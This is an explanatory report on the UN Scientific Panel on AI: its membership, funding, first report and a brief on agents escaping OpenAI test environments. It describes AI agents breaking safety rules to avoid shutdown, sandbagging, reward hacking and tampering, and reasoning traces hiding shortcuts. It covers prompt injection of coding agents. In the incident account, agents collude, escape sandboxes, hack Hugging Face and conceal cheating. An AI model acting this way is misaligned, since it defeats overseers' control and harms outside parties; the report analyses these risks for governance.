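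The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and invoked national sovereignty. She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition between countries.

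Other governments disagreed. Uruguay, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote on such an important matter and said that developing countries need a fair part in governing AI. Spain argued that AI makes countries so interdependent that no state can build the necessary rules alone. Mexico praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes on its website that it is not a regulator. Its 40 experts are unpaid and aren't allowed to recommend policies, so they are poorly placed to stifle an industry. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about the intergovernmental talks that the Panel's reports will inform. The same resolution commits governments to seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". But the United States let the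 AI resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, when it had a chance to stop it. That same day, according to the UN summary of the meeting, it forced a vote on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

### Counting the members

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups, mainly for elections. The UN's *Panel Members* lists a nationality for each of the 40 members, so readers can check the regional balance. The third column below shows how many seats each group would have if seats were allocated in proportion to its number of member states.

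| Regional group | Members | In proportion to states | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
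| Western Europe and others | 15 | 6 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |

(The United States is formally an observer in the Western group, and Türkiye belongs to two groups but votes with the Western one.)

The Western group has about 15% of the states but more than a third of the seats, two and a half times its proportional share. Latin America has the largest shortfall relative to its size. The list does not break the resolution, because the General Assembly asked for "balanced" rather than proportional representation.

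The panel complies with the limit of two members per nationality. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. Princeton University and ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, each employ two members, the most allowed from one institution.

However, members don't always work in their home countries. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Eight of the 40 work at universities in the United States, although only two are listed as American. Of the eight African members, four hold professorships in Europe or North America. These members may know the problems of their home countries very well, but fewer Panel members live with poor connectivity and scarce computing power than the table suggests.

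Rahimi-Midani had criticised the nationality limit for a different reason, fearing that it would shut out talented people, especially dual nationals, without stopping powerful states from influencing appointments behind the scenes. The list gives only one nationality for each member, so it is impossible to tell from it how the UN treated dual nationals. The list does show that the limit kept out few American institutions, because so many of them employ foreign nationals.

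Nineteen members are women and 21 are men. Before the selection, the US delegation had stressed the participation of women from the global South, and Rahimi-Midani warned that "gender balance" could become a formality. Eleven of the 19 women are nationals of African, Asian-Pacific, Latin American or Caribbean countries, including Ressa, a co-chair.

About three quarters of the members hold university posts, most of them in computer science. Members with other backgrounds include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician; and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

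### Company ties and conflicts of interest

Oweke writes that independence from technology companies was one of the few things rich and poor countries agreed on during the negotiations. He doubts that the Panel can achieve it, because four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Silvio Savarese at Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft.

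The official biographies list other company ties. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish quantum computing firm Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he moved to a research laboratory. In all, at least 11 of the 40 members work for, run or have founded a company, not counting Ressa's news site, Rappler. None of the biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

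Some members are also close to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. So Neznamov is not the only member with the kind of tie Ukraine complained about, although managing a state-owned bank is a closer tie than chairing a committee.

At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest when so many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa said that members continually update their disclosures, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the Panel strictly limits who may attend its meetings or see its documents. Members raise any worry about undue influence with one another.

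Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has published no declarations of interest for individual members, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They stress that they have no evidence of capture by industry, but they ask for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when a member must step aside. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, but it requires candidates only to disclose their interests "as part of the nomination", without saying to whom.

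In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to an investor is less direct than a salary from the company, but published declarations of interest would let readers judge how serious such ties are.

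### How the members reach agreement

Governments left detailed working rules out of the resolution because they could not agree on them. On the day of the vote, the United Kingdom urged the panel's new members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those decisions.

The members divided the work among seven groups:

1. AI science and its likely direction
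2. Uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy, including jobs
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual wellbeing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

Each member ranked the working groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole Panel met online every week. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, where they set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

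In Madrid, the members discussed what to do if one person rejected a conclusion that nearly everyone else accepted. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign it or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not block publication. Nobody refused to sign the first report.

This rule prevents one member from holding up the other 39, but it does not show readers where the members disagreed. Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and told governments to treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues think the members should have set out the competing views and the evidence for each. They also ask the Panel to publish how its members choose topics, weigh evidence and decide when they have a consensus. The United Kingdom made a similar request in February, and asked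 again in June whether the Panel would publish its method.

### The secretariat and the money

The three bodies that reviewed the candidates also supply the Panel's secretariat, which Gill coordinates. Its staff organise meetings and provide other support when members ask, but do not direct the scientific work. Governments asked the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN system. Oweke explains that they did not want to leave this job to Gill's office alone, partly because UN agencies compete for donors and for mandates on AI. Tucker and colleagues would go further and put a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientists, because Gill's office has its own policy aims.

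The General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget and told Guterres to support it "within existing resources", while the UN was short of cash. When Guterres presented his list, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting reminded him that the organisation might run out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres replied that a cause of global interest would find funding.

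The rest comes from voluntary contributions, which may come from governments, companies, foundations and other donors. Spain offered to host the first meeting in person. The *Preliminary Report* names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by money from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind help. They propose a common pool, so that nobody can trace a report to a particular government's gift. Dignum sat on the UN Advisory Body, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received Omidyar money.

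A pool would make it harder for donors to influence the panel, but it would not make the panel's income steadier. In June, Bengio told governments that further in-person meetings would be vital and asked them to keep funding these meetings. How often the 40 members can meet in person therefore depends on how much donors give.

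## What did the UN Scientific Panel's first report find?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in its first report that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue, and cites 386 works in 58 pages. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that the panel wrote the text in about a month and a half, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

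The report also describes benefits, and the best-documented ones come from AI built for a single task. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the patients it identified. General-purpose AI, the report's main subject, is harder to assess.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments may get AI regulation wrong if they act without good evidence, but they may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive studies. The members call this the "evidence dilemma" and cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the idea. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other co-chair, is also the first-named author of that report.

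Economists, for example, still disagree about how AI affects jobs, so a government waiting for them to agree would not yet have acted. Studies take a year or two, as Bengio noted at the launch. The members cite American research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), a later paper by the American researchers, puts the gap at 19%.

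The dilemma leaves open whether a government should risk acting too early or too late. The members note that mistakes with AI are "not always reversible", which is a reason to act early, but a hasty law can also do lasting damage. Bengio said governments need decisions that hold up whether progress stalls or accelerates. Rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report accidents, probably come closest to meeting that need, because governments learn from them in either case.

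### How capable was AI in spring 2026?

Ressa said the report's figures run through May 2026. The table shows the best scores on four benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
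| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing 1,507 known software flaws | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% |

The members also used two measures of the overall trend. Epoch AI, a research group, merges about 40 benchmarks into one index, on which the best models have gained 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that an agent can finish. That time has doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024.

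Several of these figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, ahead of the earlier trend. The members cited gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The members wrote that ChatGPT was approaching one billion weekly users, while OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion for its products. The newer figures strengthen the members' argument that AI is improving faster than institutions can assess it.

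### Why is AI hard to test?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives six reasons, one of which is that companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. Companies design most of the safety tests themselves and, apart from some legally required disclosures, choose which results government experts see. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Without such assessment, it writes, the public largely depends on "developer goodwill".

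Two other reasons concern the tests. If a public test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers from memory but fail on similar questions, so researchers keep more of their tests private. Many tests have also become too easy. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, as on GPQA Diamond, the test can no longer show which models are more capable.

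The next two reasons the members give are that models can deceive people, meaning that they systematically mislead people about what the models know, plan or can do, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. A model with both abilities could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, whether or not someone told it to. The members also write that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, but for this they cite a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, which is old evidence by the report's own standards.

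The last reason is the spread of AI agents. An agent may work for hours using tools without supervision, so testers have to examine a long series of actions rather than a single answer. When several agents interact, they may collude, come into conflict or fail to coordinate, and a test of one agent alone would not reveal these problems.

The members describe three responses, all incomplete. One is for testers to replace fixed questions with simulated environments in which a model has to carry out a task, such as a multi-stage cyberattack. These environments are a better guide to what a model can do in practice, but they cost more to build than question sets, and few organisations have paid for them.

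Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, which is called interpretability. They can train a second program on the model's internal signals to predict whether it is being honest, but outsiders can only do this if the company gives them deep access. The members also include the "chain of thought" here, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers, and warn that these steps must reflect how the model reached its answer. Google has since reported a failure of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a training run accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

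The third response is to keep measuring after release, using reports of accidents and data on how people use a model. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases. This works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they are used.

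### Agents, cyberattacks and biological misuse

The members call agents a "governance step change" because existing institutions developed around software that produces text or predictions for a person to use, whereas an agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members think the risk of losing control grows as people give agents more freedom. Existing checks do not reliably catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The members do not estimate the probability of losing control. They returned to the subject in September with a brief on a real incident.

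The panel's members also worry that AI is speeding up its own development. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, though the agents' success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The members add that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Their source is a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the figure probably describes only Google.

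AI agents are targets as well as possible attackers. The members cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who hid malicious instructions in documents and code that coding agents would read. The agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Most of the evidence on cyberattacks concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Within weeks, such models had found many unknown flaws in widely used software. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use such models to find flaws and break in, but defenders can also use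 them to repair software.

flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a security specialist's blog, objects that this evidence comes from Anthropic and from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and one of Anthropic's partners. The criticism is fair, because the members had warned 20 pages earlier against relying on companies' own tests. Mozilla is, however, a good source for how many bugs it fixed. The blog also complains that the members left out work by the security company AISLE, which reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with eight open-weight models. That result proves less than the blog suggests, since it is usually easier to recognise a known flaw than to discover it. Still, a panel with a mandate to record scientific disagreement should have mentioned it.

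The report's account of who can use these models is also out of date. The members wrote that developers had limited access to a select group of organisations. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and offered the same underlying model to approved organisations under the name Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

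The members say much less about biological weapons. They write that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that scientists don't understand well how large this risk is or when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Their mandate excludes military uses, so they considered only misuse by private groups and individuals.

### Surveillance, discrimination and persuasion

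AI has made it easier for governments and companies to monitor whole populations, and AI developers' demand for data gives both a reason to collect and keep more of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no figure for how common such monitoring is. The most concrete evidence is in the report's references, which include American Civil Liberties Union documentation of at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. Nearly all the people arrested were Black.

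The members cite studies of discrimination in hiring, lending and healthcare but give few numbers. They are more specific about language, noting that people speak more than 7,000 languages and AI works well in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

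The members write that 99% of deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) target girls and women, but elsewhere they make a similar claim only about pornographic deepfakes. The narrower claim is more plausible, because they also count 82 deepfakes that impersonated public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024.

The findings on persuasion are based on large experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that more training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that changing its instructions could add another 27%. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion to be probable misinformation, but false claims were as persuasive as true ones. In one experiment, a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points.

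These effects may be smaller outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

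The panel writes cautiously about elections. It describes phone calls in the United States that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. It also discusses Romania's annulled presidential election, but adds that the role of social media is one of several disputed factors. A separate risk is that governments shape models' output by controlling the media on which developers train them. In a study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues (2026) found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably.

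### Children and companion chatbots

The largest number in the chapter on rights comes from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, which estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone, a Panel member, telling the Global Dialogue that "up to one child per classroom" had reported this. "Up to" suggests that she was giving the highest rate, not the average. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, but the total in circulation is unknown.

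The members are also concerned about AI toys and about chatbots that act as friends or therapists. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. These chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as contact with a person. But many are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong or in danger. The members recount a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. When he told the chatbot he was in severe distress, it did not suggest professional help or alert an adult.

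They also write that studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, but give no reference for that figure and do not define "harmful". The lawsuits they mention contain allegations that courts have not yet ruled on. This evidence is an example of the dilemma, because it is serious enough to worry about but too thin to show how often chatbots cause harm.

### What does human oversight require?

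Many laws and company policies call for human oversight of AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, nobody has yet turned this into a requirement that an inspector could measure. The panel says such a requirement should cover whether a person can intervene, whether they can reverse what the system did, and who is accountable. For an AI agent that pays a company's bills, this might mean specifying how quickly an employee can stop a payment, how long the company has to recover the money, and which manager is accountable for a mistake.

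The panel's members write that adding a human reviewer at the end of a task, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". They think people should concentrate on work that involves great uncertainty, ethical judgement or detailed knowledge of the context, and on results that software cannot yet check. This is hard to arrange once AI agents direct other agents, because a person may see only the final result of many decisions.

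For similar reasons, the members want testers to evaluate "the deployed system", which includes the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. A model that is harmless in a laboratory may be dangerous when it has access to a bank account. Testing a chatbot's mathematics also would not show how it affects students' learning, which Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured in a study that the members describe in their chapter on education. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye were given either an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that offered guided hints, or no AI. In practice sessions, the ordinary chatbot improved students' performance by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. But on a later test without it, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

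### The 40 types of governance instrument

The members count over 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary promises by companies. UN News (2026) reported this as "more than 40 AI governance frameworks", which is a different claim because one type may have hundreds of examples. The members say they made an inventory, but the report does not include it.

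The panel finds that AI governance instruments are fragmented and concentrated in companies, and that few measure whether anything has become safer. Some have no means of measurement. Others count only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. A company could therefore train every employee in AI ethics, report full compliance and still release a dangerous product. The panel favours a mix of binding and voluntary instruments but does not say which ones work, because it found little evidence.

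### What the members could not conclude

The report lists seven areas in which the evidence is uneven or insufficient:

- **The economy:** whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth for whole countries. One forecast puts the gain in productivity below 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.
- **Jobs:** how AI will affect employment, and whether new work will be good work.
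- **Chemical and biological misuse:** how much AI helps private groups and individuals.
- **The environment:** how much energy, water and minerals AI uses, since companies have no common standard for reporting it.
- **The supply chain:** the full effects of AI, from mining and data labelling to discarded hardware.
- **Governance:** which instruments work in practice.
- **People and societies:** how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in culture, trust or political participation.

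The last of these gaps weakens one of the report's strongest claims. The members write in their chapter on democracy that fakes and manufactured agreement "corrode the shared reality" on which civil society depends. But they write in their list of evidence gaps that the path from individual use to such effects "remains poorly understood". The second statement fits their evidence better, since most of that evidence comes from experiments and individual cases.

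Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel's members admit elsewhere that researchers have not solved the problem of keeping agents controllable. The members may have left it out because they consider the lack of reliable methods a finding in itself. But someone who reads only the list could miss one of the largest uncertainties in the report.

### Do the findings amount to recommendations?

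The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not allowed to prescribe policy, but its report comes close in several places. The members write that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They argue against banning all use of generative AI by minors, because a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. They describe a permanent forum at the UN as "one promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists.

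The clearest case is in the chapter on democracy: "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture." In other words, governments should regulate how platforms and models target and influence people, instead of judging individual posts. At the launch, Ressa called this the "strongest directional claim" in the report.

Bengio said that the Panel deals with truth and leaves preferences to governments, which gives a test for such sentences. The statement that a ban would cut children off from useful applications passes because it describes a consequence, although the members leave out what a ban might prevent. The demand to evaluate whole systems also passes, as advice on scientific method. The sentence on legal incentives fails because the members are asking for a kind of law. The sentence on the "most urgent" shift also fails, because the members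 had to weigh free expression, safety and other values against one another to rank urgency.

These lapses are mild, because the members do not name a law, a country or a deadline. When a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not their role. The members relaxed the rule for general statements that commit no government to a particular measure, but not for this specific and disputed proposal.

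### What does "broad consensus" mean?

In the report's disclaimer, the members declare "a broad consensus" and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence used nearly the same wording, including "unilateral", in its 2024 disclaimer, but its members claimed only a majority consensus.

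Ressa described the agreement more strongly at the launch, calling the findings "the minimum we all agree on". This is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, under which no member has to endorse every point. All 40 members signed the report, but under those terms a signature shows only that a member accepted the report as a whole, not that they accepted any particular sentence. A government that wants to rely on one finding should therefore look at the studies behind it. This is harder for some governments because the UN published the summary in six languages but the full report, with its references and disclaimer, only in English and French.

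The co-chairs' own statements go further than the report. In the press release, Ressa said that on the present path "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises" (United Nations, 2026). In the report, the members jointly wrote that the benefits are real but depend on what governments and institutions choose to do.

### Does the report hide the people responsible?

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the UN Scientific Panel's definition of AI, which he compares with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in the AI Act. The panel's definition, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", contains neither phrase and does not mention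 objectives or the people who set them.

Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, calls the result "the system from nowhere". If AI appears to act by itself, he argues, governments will ask what it does and forget to ask which company built it that way. His best example is the report's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations. In his account, companies produced the flattery by training models on people's ratings of their answers, which tended to favor agreeable ones, and executives released the products because they profit from keeping users engaged.

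He is right about the definition and about that sentence. The members also write of AI systems "rewarded for validation" without saying who rewards them. The definition's wording could matter because some governments may copy it into their own policies, and a definition that doesn't mention designers gives a court or regulator less help in finding who is responsible.

Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The members write that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". They also state that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and discuss the legal accountability of developers and of the organisations that use AI. Salvaggio approves of their statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, but treats it as an exception. He also accuses them of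 relying on benchmarks without acknowledging the limits of benchmarks, although they devote much of a chapter to those limits.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Salvaggio holds that a model does not learn to lie, because its developers trained and prompted it in ways that made lying one route to its objective. The panel's members are more interested in behaviour that developers did not intend and may not notice. Both views can be true of the same model, since a company may be fully responsible for a system that behaves in ways its engineers neither wanted nor foresaw. A better definition would mention the people who build AI and set its goals. The members could adopt one in their next annual report, which is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

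## What did the UN Scientific Panel conclude from the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

The UN Scientific Panel concluded that the incident brought together all the conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system. It added that stopping the incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable systems. The panel published this assessment on 21 September 2026 in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Two weeks later, three researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had mistaken a company's failings for a property of its models.

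The Panel had already warned about agents that violate their instructions in its *Preliminary Report*, and the brief returns to that subject. The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions on the same web page. On 30 September that page still listed only the first version, and the Panel seems to have published neither a revision nor a second brief.

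### What happened between May and July 2026

OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large open collection of AI models and data sets. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI described as "even more capable".

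Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. It attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, with no human attacker directing it (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. It also disclosed that they had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they turned down fewer hacking tasks than usual. Testers have a good reason to use this setting, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

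On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, which included the steps it was taking to prevent a repeat. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated as third parties, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The investigators found that around 1,200 agents had worked together on a message board to cheat on the task OpenAI was testing them on. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, looking for the answers. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that OpenAI missed several chances to notice. An internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May.

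The account by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agrees with this. The panel reported that the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It also reported that the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems, and that no human directed the individual steps.

### The three conditions for losing control

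Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, set out the three conditions in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief. The conditions are that an AI system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), that it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and that its environment allows it to do so. Bengio said that researchers had long warned about this combination, and that in the summer of 2026 it occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory".

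The misaligned goal was to obtain the answers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could do security work, and stolen answers would have given them a high score without that skill. Capability is the easiest condition to establish, since the agents broke into a technology company's systems, and hacking was the skill OpenAI was testing. The environment allowed the break-in because the restrictions had gaps and nobody at OpenAI recognised what the early signs meant.

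Each condition suggests a different remedy. A developer can hardly remove the capability from a model that it wants to be good at security, but it can build stronger barriers and watch them more closely, which engineers know how to do. Correcting the goal is the hardest of the three because developers would have to change how they train models.

The members describe the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, not as a severe loss of control in itself. Their definition of loss of control would have allowed a harsher judgment, because it requires only that people lack reliable control, and for weeks OpenAI did not reliably constrain these agents.

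Bengio's contrast with a laboratory needs some qualification. The agents damaged real systems, but they did so during a company's own training and tests, with some of their usual refusals switched off or weakened. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about the risks of developing and testing such models than about the products the public uses.

### What the members infer about training

The members offer two explanations. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. If that were the full explanation, better engineering would solve most of the problem. The second, which worries them more, is that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

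The reasoning starts from how developers train agents. They let an agent attempt many tasks, score each attempt and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose an agent has to repair a computer program and is scored on how many automatic tests the program passes. The agent could get full marks without repairing anything by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Training would then make such behaviour, known as reward hacking, more likely. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself, for instance by altering the recorded result.

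Concealment can arise in the same way. If developers penalise only the cheating they notice, training may favour undetected cheating. According to the Panel, greater capability makes this worse because it can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide its actions.

The agents behaved as this theory predicts, but the incident alone can't establish which part of their training was responsible. In keeping with their mandate, the panel's members did no investigation of their own and relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's findings and wider research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reports that two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, so three people could have read only a fraction of them closely. OpenAI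 did not redact anything else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where they noted it.

Bengio also argues that this was not an isolated observation. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that agents from Anthropic, a main competitor of OpenAI, had also broken into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. These incidents support the claim that training can produce agents that ignore limits. They give less support to the claim that agents adopt their own goals, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them.

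### What the members leave uncertain

The members do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Tucker and colleagues quote them as writing that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others think such outcomes highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The members do not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

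That position is reasonable, because stopping one group of agents is weak evidence that the next, more capable group can be stopped. But it doesn't much help a finance ministry, which has to decide how much to spend on a danger that might be remote or close.

Another open question is whether the safeguards that engineers design today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. A sentence later, the press release states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the incident shows only that one company's safeguards failed. The members' interest in methods from other industries also suggests that they think the traditional model still has some value.

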